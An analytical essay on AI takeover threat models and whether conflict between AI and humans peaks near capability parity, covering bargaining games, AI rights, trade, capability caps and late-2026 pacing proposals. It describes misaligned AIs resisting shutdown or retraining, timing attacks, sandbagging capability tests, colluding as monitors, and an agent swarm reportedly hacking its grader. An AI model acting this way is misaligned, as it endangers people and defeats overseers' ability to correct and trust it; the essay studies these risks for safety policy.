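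A failed takeover attempt by a weak AI might do limited damage and leave people in control. A long fight between equals would probably destroy the most. A one-sided takeover might involve little fighting, but people would lose control permanently and might all die. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thinks the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people is closer to 50% than 99%.

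In the attack model, if thresholds are again evenly spread, the chance of an attack is p. If the damage from a fight is proportional to p(1 − p), as wasted effort is in Tullock's contest, then the expected damage from fighting is proportional to p²(1 − p), which peaks at p = 2/3. Even if the loss of control did no further harm, expected damage would be greatest after parity, because stronger AIs attack more often.

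Adding the harm from lost control moves the peak later still. If that harm is a third of the damage from an evenly matched war, total expected harm peaks at a p of 72%. If it is at least twice the damage from such a war, total expected harm keeps rising until defeat is certain. Most people who worry about AI takeover think that permanent disempowerment would be far worse than a war, so on these assumptions they should expect no peak before that point.

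*Less capable misaligned ASIs imply more suffering*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a different conclusion because it considers only suffering, and only cases in which the AI wins. A very strong artificial superintelligence (ASI) might kill everyone within days or even hours. A weaker one would have to use slower, cruder methods, so the fighting would last longer. It might also need people afterwards, as workers or as parts of systems it couldn't yet build. The post compares this to factory farming, which exists because people can't yet make meat and leather as cheaply without animals. It describes a "dangerous middle zone" in which an AI is strong enough to defeat humanity but too weak to do so quickly or to manage without people.

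This argument puts the peak in suffering at intermediate capability, but not necessarily at parity with humans. All the AIs in the argument win, so the one that causes the most suffering is the weakest AI that can win. How long the suffering lasts also depends on how fast the winner improves. If it learned to replace human workers within a year, the period of intermediate capability would be short. A quick takeover is better only for someone who cares much more about suffering than about death. The post treats suffering separately from the risks of extinction and lost control.

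According to the post, the most serious objection to acting on its argument is that a weak AI's failed rebellion might serve as a warning shot, alerting people in time to prevent something worse. Suppose a failed attempt does 5 units of harm and a later loss of control would do 100. The attempt does more good than harm if people respond by cutting the chance of that later loss by more than 5 percentage points. But the AIs most likely to provide such a warning are desperate or overconfident. A patient AI waiting for near-certain victory would give no warning of its own, and precautions that stopped a reckless AI might not stop a patient one.

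## What could keep the peace while strengths are close?

The more an AI gains from peace, the better its odds of winning must be before an attack makes sense. Several proposals would therefore give AIs something to lose. Salib and Goldstein (2026) develop one of these in detail in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages it, as companies can.

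### Why both sides might attack

Under current law, an AI belongs to the company that made it. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80%. The AI would gain by resisting, but police and governments would probably take the company's side. Limited action would be risky for both sides. For example, an AI that killed one executive to avoid shutdown would face reprisals from many more people. In Salib and Goldstein's game, "attack" therefore means trying to disempower the other side permanently. Shutting down or retraining the AI counts as an attack by humans.

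| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave the AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better to attack whatever the other does. If the other attacks, attacking gives it 1,000 instead of nothing, and if the other holds back, attacking gives it 5,000 instead of 3,000. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although both would prefer peace.

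The payoffs assume a large advantage from striking first. Peace yields 6,000 in total, so if the winner can gain no more than that, a surprise attack worth 5,000 on average must succeed at least 83% of the time. If war destroyed a fifth of the total, the dilemma would arise only if a surprise attack succeeded more than 62.5% of the time, the same threshold as in the bargaining model. When two sides are closely matched, the chance of success might be above or below that threshold. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games are possible and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

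Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects humans to shut it down. A right not to be deleted might help a little. In one version of the game, this right gives an AI 1,500 for obeying an owner who exploits it, and leaves humans 3,500. The AI would get only 1,000 by rebelling, so it does better to obey. But the arrangement is fragile, because the AI must get more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000. If a surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would not be enough to satisfy both. The right is also a burden on humans for as long as it lasts, so the AI would have reason to expect them to withdraw it.

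### Trade instead of a truce

A contract not to fight would not keep the peace, because the winner of a war would leave no court to enforce it. But a court could enforce a smaller contract, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time, by making either side pay if it cheated. For such trade, the AI would also need secure property. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Portugal, where the Inquisition seized so many merchants' assets that foreigners became reluctant to trade with the others.

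In their example, each exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each has gained 5,001, slightly more than it would have got from a successful surprise attack. At one exchange a day, that would take about four and a half years.

In this calculation, later gains are worth as much as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting them would generally just mean that more rounds of trade are needed, but that is true only if the discounting is very mild. If each exchange were worth 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series would add up to only 3,000, so no amount of trade would be worth more than a successful attack. Trade can be worth more only if the decline is less than 0.06% per exchange. The same limit applies to the chance, at each exchange, that the whole arrangement collapses. Staying under the limit is easier if trade is frequent or if exchanges become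 more valuable over time.

Trade also doesn't remove the fear of being attacked. Each side should trade if it expects peace, but attack if it expects an attack. Salib and Goldstein accept this and call the situation a "stag hunt", a game in which cooperation gives the best outcome, but only if both sides cooperate. How much trust each side needs depends on how much trade it expects.

| Exchanges expected | Value of trade to each side | Confidence in the other side needed to choose trade |
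|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 20% |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 9% |

At 1,667 exchanges, peace therefore becomes possible only if the two sides trust each other almost completely. At 5,000 exchanges, even a rather suspicious AI should trade. Legal rights could also help here, because passing a law in an AI's favour is evidence that people intend to trade.

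The evidence that trade reduces violence comes from studies of humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade between countries to peace as studies finding the opposite. These results make the proposal more plausible, but none of these groups expected its trading partner to stop needing it within a few years.

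### When people have less to sell

Salib and Goldstein think trade could last well past parity because of comparative advantage, though they set aside AIs so strong that they need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. In their example, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour. She does better to pay an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long, because she can earn $500 in that half-hour. An AI whose only goal was to discover prime numbers might similarly pay people to maintain its computers, so that it could use all its computing power on primes.

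Whether trade could keep the peace depends on what the AI is short of. An AI short of computer chips could gain by hiring people, because people don't need chips to live. But people do need energy, so an AI short of energy would do better to take over the power supply and, in Salib and Goldstein's words, "let humans starve in the dark."

Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that people can live on what they earn. The accountant accepts $300 because it covers her needs. If an AI gained only $5 from a day of human work, it would pay no more than $5, and it might prefer to have the worker's land. Mohseni objects to Salib and Goldstein's proposal on similar grounds, arguing that the gains from trade disappear as AI stops depending on people.

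If both sides know when trade will end, they may fight long before then. If they know that the hundredth exchange will be the last, each should attack instead of making it, because neither will have future trade to protect. But then neither has a reason to wait at the ninety-ninth exchange, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier one, back to the first. Salib and Goldstein's peaceful outcome therefore requires that nobody knows in advance when trade will end. An AI with a clear plan to replace all human workers within two years could undermine that outcome, because it would roughly know the end date.

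### Would rights make AI stronger?

An AI that can earn money can also buy computers, weapons or political influence. Rights meant to prevent a war could therefore speed up the shift in power that gives humans a reason to start one.

Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI that could win might still prefer trade if trade were worth more, so its ability to win is not what matters most. They would also deny AIs any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. Courts could stop recognising the property of an AI that used it to become more dangerous. Fines can also deter AIs once they own something.

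The bargaining model shows when the benefits of trade would outweigh the danger. Suppose war destroys a fraction d of what is at stake, while peaceful trade increases it by a fraction g. If both sides are very patient, peace can survive a single drop in humans' chance of winning of up to

(d + g) / (1 − d).

When d is 0.2 and there is no trade, the limit is 25 percentage points. If trade adds a fifth to the total, the limit doubles to 50 points. Rights that produced those gains would make peace safer if humans lost 20 points as a result, but not if they lost 60. These figures assume the best case for humans, in which they receive all the gains beyond what it takes to keep the AI from fighting.

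The rights look most useful when they create a lot of trade and shift power slowly. Restrictions on how AIs spend their money would help only if people could trace the spending, since an AI could hire a company to do research for it or lend money to someone who would. The restrictions also rely on courts and police, which an AI far stronger than people could ignore, so this protection would fail sooner than trade might.

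### More than two players

By the time an AI can rival humanity, each may depend on the other. Suppose people rely on the AI to run power grids and the AI relies on people to repair its data centres, so that a successful surprise attack is worth only 2,500 to either side. Each side is then better off keeping the peace if it expects the other to do the same, even without new rights.

Dependence doesn't keep the peace if only people are dependent. A surprise attack is still worth 5,000 to the AI, so it should attack whatever people do. People who realise this should attack too, although they would prefer peace. Dependence therefore has to be mutual, and the AI's dependence would shrink as robots learned to do the repairs. A company that built an AI might have a lot of influence over it at first and very little later.

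Humans do not act as a single group either. Salib and Goldstein point out that a company that shuts down an AI gets most of the benefit, while everyone shares the risk of retaliation. The company might therefore attack even when humanity as a whole would do better if it didn't.

An AI would also have to trust everyone able to attack it. If five governments could each shut it down, and each had an independent 90% chance of keeping the peace, the chance that all five did would be only 59%. With ten governments, it would fall to 35%. By the table above, an AI that expected 2,000 exchanges should trade if there were five governments but attack if there were ten. People would have the same problem with many independent AIs. With many players instead of two, peace in the trading game is still possible and still needs trust, but that trust is harder to get.

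### Paying a weak AI to come forward

A developer could also offer a deal to a misaligned AI that is still too weak to have much chance of winning. The AI would get resources to use for its own ends in return for admitting that its goals differ from the developer's, or for pointing out flaws in its training. The admission could be valuable because more capable models trained in the same way might have the same problem.

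Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of winning and expects to be replaced soon, so that both peace without a deal and a failed attack are worth nothing to it. If the developer offers it 20% of what it would gain by winning, accepting is better than attacking as long as the AI thinks the developer is more than 50% likely to keep its promise. At parity, the AI would have a 50% chance of winning, so the developer would have to offer more than half, even if the AI were certain to receive it. Deals like this are therefore most promising well before parity.

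How much humans would have to concede also depends on what the AI wants. An AI that wanted a fixed amount of computing time might be satisfied with a small concession. But if it wanted as many resources as possible and had a 10% chance of winning a conflict, it would reject any offer worth less than a tenth of what it hoped to seize.

Making the promise credible is harder. Once the AI has confessed, the developer has what it wanted and can shut the AI down without keeping the promise. The AI can't sue, and anything it receives legally belongs to its owner. The AI may also suspect the offer is a test, since developers often place models in invented situations to see whether they will hide their goals.

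A developer could reduce these doubts by giving the money to an independent trustee before making the offer, and by never making false offers in tests. Property rights for AIs would help more, because a court could then enforce the payment. But an AI with ordinary goals might falsely confess to a hidden one to collect the reward, so the developer would need some way to check confessions. People would also need a way to hold the AI to its own promises, and Mohseni argues that these promises are most likely to work if people secure them while they still have leverage.

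### Keeping a war limited

If a war did begin, the damage could still vary widely. Goldstein uses another stag hunt to show why restraint might fail. Each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one fights a total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Restraint is the better choice for a side only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to show restraint too.

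Enemies who can't negotiate often rely on what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, which are solutions that stand out to everyone. If people have to choose the same positive number without talking, they tend to choose 1. In war, a shoreline or a national border can be a focal point. China and the United States confined their fighting to Korea instead of attacking each other's territory. The rule against using nuclear weapons is another clear limit, since any use would break it.

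Goldstein argues that humans and AI would lack many of these limits. A limit works best when both sides have something similar to protect. Armies may spare enemy civilians partly because they want the enemy to spare their own. But any AI might be able to fight, so there may be no AI civilians. AIs may have no cities either, and their data centres may be inside human ones. A ban on biological weapons would protect only people.

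He suggests creating the missing lines deliberately. Developers could keep civilian and military AIs clearly separate, or people could publish a "price list", an idea the physicist Leo Szilard proposed in 1955. The list would match each human city with a computing cluster that people would destroy if an AI attacked the city. The threat would do little to deter an AI with copies elsewhere, so the clusters would have to be hard to replace.

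These limits are mainly useful near parity. If an AI became strong enough to get more than 0.4 from total war against restrained humans, total war would be its better choice whatever the humans did.

Limiting war could also make it more common, because the less a war would destroy, the less both sides gain by making a deal instead. Suppose two sides are dividing a pot worth 1, and a limited war would destroy 0.2 of it and a total war 0.8. If both sides expected a limited war, a disagreement of more than 25 percentage points about the odds of winning would rule out a deal. If they expected a total war, no disagreement about the odds would rule one out. Focal points should make each war less harmful, but they might not reduce the number of wars.

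### Territory and votes

Goldstein also suggests giving AIs a state with its own territory, for example in Antarctica. A border would give both sides an obvious place to stop fighting, and moving data centres to the territory would take them out of human cities. The AIs would also have something to lose. But an AI that kept copies outside its territory might not care much about defending it, while one that moved there entirely would gain a base where people could no longer easily switch it off. If handing over the territory cut humans' chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points at once, the offer could itself create a reason for war. A border would also do little to stop an AI that had become strong enough to cross it safely.

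His other political proposal is to let AIs take part in democracy, either as citizens of existing countries or in a democratic state of their own. He bases this on the finding that democracies almost never fight each other. One common explanation is that voters suffer in wars and can remove leaders who start them. That explanation might not apply to a state whose voters were millions of copies of one model, since they would probably all vote the same way. If AIs became citizens of existing countries and every copy had a vote, whoever could run the most copies would win elections.

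Salib and Goldstein's framework makes no strong prediction about whether AIs should have political rights. Votes would help AIs protect their property from future governments, which would make people's promises more believable. But if politics is mostly a struggle over public spending, giving AIs the vote would shift money away from people without creating new wealth. Foreign companies and immigrants who can't vote often have secure contracts anyway, because governments benefit from their trade.

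A cap on the AIs' share of seats would slow the loss of human control, though a disciplined minority of AIs could still cast the deciding votes when two human parties disagree. Unlike a fence around a data centre, a constitution might still constrain AIs somewhat after they became more capable than humans, if they had come to value the system or needed its rules to settle disputes with one another. Otherwise, they could use their seats to remove the cap.

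## Would slower or faster deployment lower the risk?

If conflict is unusually likely in a range of AI capability around parity with humans, developers and governments could stop below that range, cross it quickly, cross it slowly, or advance through it in steps, pausing after each one.

### How long AI stays in the range

Suppose that AI developed at full speed would take 6 months to pass through the range where its capabilities closely match humans', and that conflict has a 2% chance of starting each month in that range. The chance that conflict starts before AI leaves the range is then 1 − 0.98⁶, or 11%. If developers slowed the passage to 24 months and the monthly risk stayed the same, the chance would rise to 38%.

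Slowing down might also make each month safer. The table shows how much safer it would have to be.

| Monthly hazard during a slow crossing | Chance of conflict over 24 months |
|---|---|
| 2% | 38% |
| 1% | 21% |
| 0.5% | 11% |
| 0.4% | 9% |
| 0.125% | 3% |

The slow crossing is less risky than the fast one only if it cuts the hazard below about 0.5% a month. When the hazard is small, the total risk is roughly the monthly hazard multiplied by the number of months, so taking four times as long lowers the total risk only if the hazard falls by more than three quarters.

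Similarly, a pause lowers the total risk only if it makes the next advance safer, as well as being safe itself. Suppose AI advances in six one-month bursts at full speed, with a three-month pause after each. Even if the hazard drops to 0.2% a month during the pauses, the total risk is 15%, which is higher than for a fast crossing, because the bursts are as dangerous as before and the pauses add a little more risk. But if people learn enough in the first pause to halve the hazard in the remaining five bursts, the total falls to 10%.

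Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell give a general version of the exposure argument in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). They study technology as a whole, and the catastrophe they have in mind is the end of civilisation. Let λ(A) be the hazard at technology level A, and v the speed at which technology advances. The hazard accumulated along the way is

∫ λ(A)/v dA.

If the hazard at any moment depends only on the level of technology, advancing twice as fast halves the total hazard, because civilisation spends half as long at each level.

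Aschenbrenner and Trammell also argue that as a society grows richer, it should give up more consumption to reduce risk, because it gains less from a little extra consumption and has a better future to protect. Under fairly broad conditions, the hazard first rises with technology and then falls. They call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the hump-shaped curve that economists once proposed for inequality.

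The parity claim also implies that risk rises and then falls, but it explains the fall differently. In Aschenbrenner and Trammell's model, the danger fades because people pay for safety. Under the parity claim, fights become rarer because one side has become too strong to resist. Getting through the dangerous period quickly therefore leads to safety in their model, but not necessarily under the parity claim.

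### Why speed can be dangerous in itself

Aschenbrenner and Trammell recognise that their conclusion can fail if advancing creates danger in itself, separately from the level reached. The power-shift argument is one example, because a declining side has more reason to attack when its chance of winning is about to fall sharply. If the hazard rises in proportion to speed, the shorter exposure offsets the increase. If it rises more than proportionally, slowing down is safer.

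Fast change also makes measurements go out of date sooner. Suppose the AI's chance of winning a war rises steadily from 10% to 90% as it crosses the range, and humans rely on test results that are two months old. They would underestimate the AI's chance by about 27 percentage points if the crossing took 6 months, but by about 7 if it took 24. If a war would destroy a fifth of what the two sides were fighting over, no deal would be acceptable to both once their estimates differed by more than 25 points. Of these two crossings, only the 6-month one would produce a disagreement that large.

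AI development has recently sped up enough for this to matter. OpenAI has published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on text from its own codebase that it had held out of their training. Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and it falls as prediction improves. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

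If the middle range had a fixed width on this scale, crossing it would now take less than three and a half months instead of 24. At a constant hazard of 2% a month, the total risk would fall from 38% to 7%. If the hazard also rose sevenfold, to 14% a month, the total risk would be about 40%, almost the same as before the speed-up. Nobody knows which assumption about the hazard is closer to the truth, or how to convert log-perplexity into a chance of winning a war.

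### The danger beyond the range

The benefit of moving quickly through the period when AI and humans are closely matched depends on what AI can do afterward. Suppose people need 36 months from the start of that period to learn how to build AIs they can trust, and that the danger then ends. Suppose also that during the period there is a 2% chance of a fight each month and the AI wins half of all fights, so people have a 1% chance of losing control each month. After the period, the AI could take over without a fight, and the chance of that would be 3% a month.

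| | 6 months in the range, 30 beyond it | 24 months in the range, 12 beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a resisted fight | 11% | 38% |
| Chance that humans lose control | 62% | 45% |
| Chance that humans lose control if there is no danger beyond the range | 6% | 21% |

The slow crossing is more than three times as likely to lead to a fight but much less likely to end in a loss of control. On these assumptions, it is the better way to keep control whenever the monthly chance of losing it is higher beyond the range than inside it. Even if they agreed on every number, someone who wants to avoid a war would cross fast, and someone who wants to avoid a permanent takeover would cross slowly.

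Stopping below the range for all 36 months would avoid both dangers if every developer complied. If the chance of someone breaking the agreement were 2% each month, it would have a 48% chance of lasting that long. A permanent stop would also require the less capable AIs to be very safe, because even a 0.1% monthly risk from them adds up to about 70% over a century.

### Caps and halts

Goldstein proposes capping increases in AI capabilities to prevent power shifts. If the odds of winning a war stop changing, a division that both sides accept this year should still suit them next year, and neither has to worry that the other will grow stronger and demand more.

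This works at any level of capability, so we can't use the argument to decide where to set the cap. A cap at parity would remove the danger from rapid change but would keep AI inside the range indefinitely. Even if that lowered the hazard to 0.5% a month, the chance of conflict within ten years would be 45%. People would have to set the cap below the range or use the time to lower the hazard much further.

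A cap on what each model can do also wouldn't keep the overall balance of power constant, because AIs could still become more numerous, richer or better organised. Goldstein describes a series of steps they might take, none of which would require a more capable model. AIs might begin with strikes at companies that employ them, then pool resources for research, and later form police forces to protect one another. Eventually they might levy taxes and resist attacks from small states.

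A cap or a long pause could also change when a misaligned AI chooses to act, because waiting makes sense only if it raises the AI's overall chance of winning. Suppose an AI cares only about eventually winning, and would have a 30% chance if it attacked now and a 50% chance if it survived a six-month pause and then attacked. If people have a 2% chance of shutting it down in each month of the pause, waiting gives it a 44% chance overall, so it waits. If developers use the pause for thorough inspections that raise the monthly chance of shutdown to 10%, waiting gives it only a 27% chance, so it attacks immediately.

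The inspections would therefore provoke a fight but lower the AI's chance of winning it from 44% to 30%. Anyone who fears a takeover more than a war should probably accept that tradeoff. Under a permanent cap, an AI of this kind would have no reason to wait, so it would be more important that AIs have something to lose by fighting.

Mohseni studies when humans would choose to halt AI development. In his model, humans and an AI reach an agreement, and humans then decide whether to let the AI become more capable and less dependent on them. If they halt, both sides keep what they have. If they don't, the two sides bargain again on new terms. Humans halt whenever they expect the later agreement to leave them worse off, which becomes more likely as the AI's future independence and bargaining power increase.

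Halting development can waste a great deal. Suppose people currently get 60 units and the AI gets 40. A more capable AI would raise the total to 200, but would bargain so well that people got only 50. People would therefore halt development and keep their 60, although both sides would have preferred a split of 90 for people and 110 for the AI. If the AI could commit in advance to leaving people 90, they would let development continue. Mohseni proves that when an AI can make such a commitment, humans halt only if no later division would make one side better off without making the other worse off.

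An AI that cared enough about people would also solve the problem, because it would offer generous terms later even without a promise. A promise is hard to enforce because the AI may one day outthink whoever enforces it. Mohseni therefore recommends building ways to bind AIs while people can still halt development.

In this model, a halt is a peaceful version of preventive war. Unlike a declining state, people can stop their rival from growing without attacking it, as long as the AI can't resist. Mohseni assumes that a halt always works. Near parity it might fail, and trying to halt a misaligned AI could start a fight. So if people will need a halt, they should call it well before parity.

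They also need a sensible rule for when to use it. A rule based on capability alone would reward AIs for hiding what they can do, so Mohseni recommends also monitoring how much the AI still depends on people for labour, chips and power. An AI could deliberately fail a capability test, but it might find it harder to hide signs of growing independence, such as thousands of robots repairing data centres.

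### What people could do with the time

Under the exposure argument, each month in the middle range adds risk. Carlsmith takes nearly the opposite view in his 2025 essay *AI for AI safety*. He describes a "sweet spot" in which AIs are capable enough to help greatly with safety research but people can still prevent them from seizing control. If developers slow down at that stage, the extra months could be more useful than any earlier ones.

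Suppose AIs in the middle range triple the speed of safety research, so the 36 months of work in the earlier example take 12. If people stay in the range for those 12 months, they have an 11% chance of losing control. If they cross it in 6 months instead, they finish only half the work there. Even if the stronger AIs beyond the range also work at triple speed, the other half takes another 6 months, and the total chance of losing control is 22%.

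A fast crossing looks better if stronger AIs are much better researchers. If they made safety work ten times faster, the second half would take less than two months, and the total risk would again be about 11%. But people would then rely on safety research by AIs they could no longer control. Much of the disagreement about speed therefore depends on whether people could check that work, or whether an AI able to do it could also corrupt it unnoticed.

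The sweet spot differs slightly from the dangerous range. At parity, people can't reliably stop an AI from taking control, so the most useful time to extend is the period before parity, when AIs are already good researchers but would probably lose a conflict with humans. Carlsmith's argument therefore supports spending a long time near the lower edge of the dangerous range more than it supports moving slowly through all of it.

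Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar point about timing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He thinks the 2023 proposals to pause AI made little sense because the models of the time couldn't deceive, cheat or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He writes that current models are a rich source of evidence about what can go wrong, and he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if people spend it on alignment.

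More time doesn't always help, and another part of Mohseni's paper shows how it can make things worse when many different AIs are in use. Suppose that well-aligned AIs leave people 20% of the resources, that misaligned AIs leave them nothing, and that each kind spreads in proportion to the resources it keeps. If monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs and take away 60% of what those AIs hold, the expected penalty is 30%. This is more than the 20% that misaligned AIs gain by leaving people nothing, so the misaligned AIs die out. If monitors catch only a quarter of them, the penalty falls to 15% and the misaligned AIs spread, so each extra month lets them spread further.

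There is also a tipping point if the monitors are AIs from the same population. In the example with the 30% penalty, misaligned AIs die out if they start at less than a third of the population, but if they start at more, they make up so many of the monitors that they take over. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

### Training, internal use and public release

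"Deployment" can mean several things, and slowing one may not slow the others. Training a more capable model creates a new potential opponent, and the computers that trained it can soon run many copies of it. Delaying the training run postpones that shift in power, although researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime.

Internal use begins when a company puts a model to work on its own projects, often long before selling it. If the model helps build its successor, the shift in power can accelerate itself. A misaligned AI at this stage would be close to the computers, code and safety tests that people rely on to control it, while most governments and outside researchers would know little about it.

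Public release gives AIs more customers, money and access to ordinary businesses, and can make people depend on them. But it also lets outsiders test the model and use it for their own defence, which may make humans' and AIs' estimates of each other's strength more accurate.

Under the bargaining model, delaying an AI's release while using it internally could therefore be the worst combination. The company's AI would keep getting stronger, but most of the people who would have to respond would be judging it by an older version. Delaying internal use does more to slow the power shift.

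### What developers did in late 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They noted that each company and country is under strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet. He proposed giving outside evaluators almost the same access as employees, then coordinating among democracies,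 and then coordinating with authoritarian governments.

In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed legislation and described steps that Anthropic had already taken. The steps affect all three stages of deployment:

- Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make later models more capable.
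- It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

Anthropic delayed training to give itself time to improve its alignment work and its protection of the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to copy to steal the model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks a very substantial delay, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on that post says Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

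The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the training delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than the length of the delay. The median postponement in the group's model is only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can start the later run with better methods.

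The group expects waiting periods before internal use to help more. Amodei suggested that the law should initially require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The estimates below assume that developers observe the wait throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Waiting period | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
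| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The longer waiting period would delay the second milestone more than the first, lengthening the time between them by roughly 1.5 to 3 months. If the dangerous range lay between the two, people would have two more months to prepare before AI entered it, but AI would also stay in it longer. At a constant hazard of 2% a month, the longer stay would add at most 3 to 6 percentage points to the risk. The waiting period would still be worthwhile if people used the extra time to lower the hazard enough to offset the longer stay.

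Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree less about whether to slow down than about how much. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland and colleagues would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. They think making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China. If they are right, no single country can slow its way through the period when AI and human capabilities are closely matched, because a rival could get through it first.

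### Limits relative to people

On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before each step up. This is close to the policy of advancing in steps, except that the length of each pause would depend on progress in safety.

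Such limits need a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him as admitting that publishing the figures shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. Pachocki thinks the need for shared safety measures outweighs that concern.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December with his own company's figures. Developers measure perplexity before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan argues that perplexity therefore misses much of what makes a model capable. He adds that companies could easily game it, and that a limit on perplexity would push them towards more reinforcement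 learning.

Despite Kaplan's objections, a limit based on perplexity might be harder for an AI to cheat than one based on capability tests, even if the developer could cheat it easily. An AI that expects a halt has a reason to do badly on capability tests, but it would have more trouble hiding its skill at predicting text, because training directly corrects poor predictions.

### Does anyone cite parity?

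None of these proposals gives conflict between closely matched sides as a reason for slowing down. Amodei comes nearest when he calls the present "this most treacherous stretch of the journey", which implies that a safer stretch could follow. He doesn't argue that AIs would be more likely to fight at equal strength than when they were stronger. His concern is that capabilities are growing faster than people's ability to understand and control them. The employees who signed the July statement also worry about this, and Kaplan says he wants to avoid AI improving itself without human oversight. Lifland and colleagues want to prevent anyone from building AIs that could threaten humanity's existence before people know how to make them safe.

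Altman and Brockman are mainly concerned about AI that is far more capable than humans. They write that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control." That is a reason to keep AI from getting too far ahead, even if no AI ever fought anyone.

If the parity claim is true, their proposal could raise the risk of conflict, because a limit set slightly above human ability might hold AI close to parity for years. Even a limit at human level might not be low enough to avoid this, since many copies of a model with human-level skills could together rival humanity. The limit would still reduce the chance of an easy takeover, but people would need another way to prevent conflict while the limit was in place.
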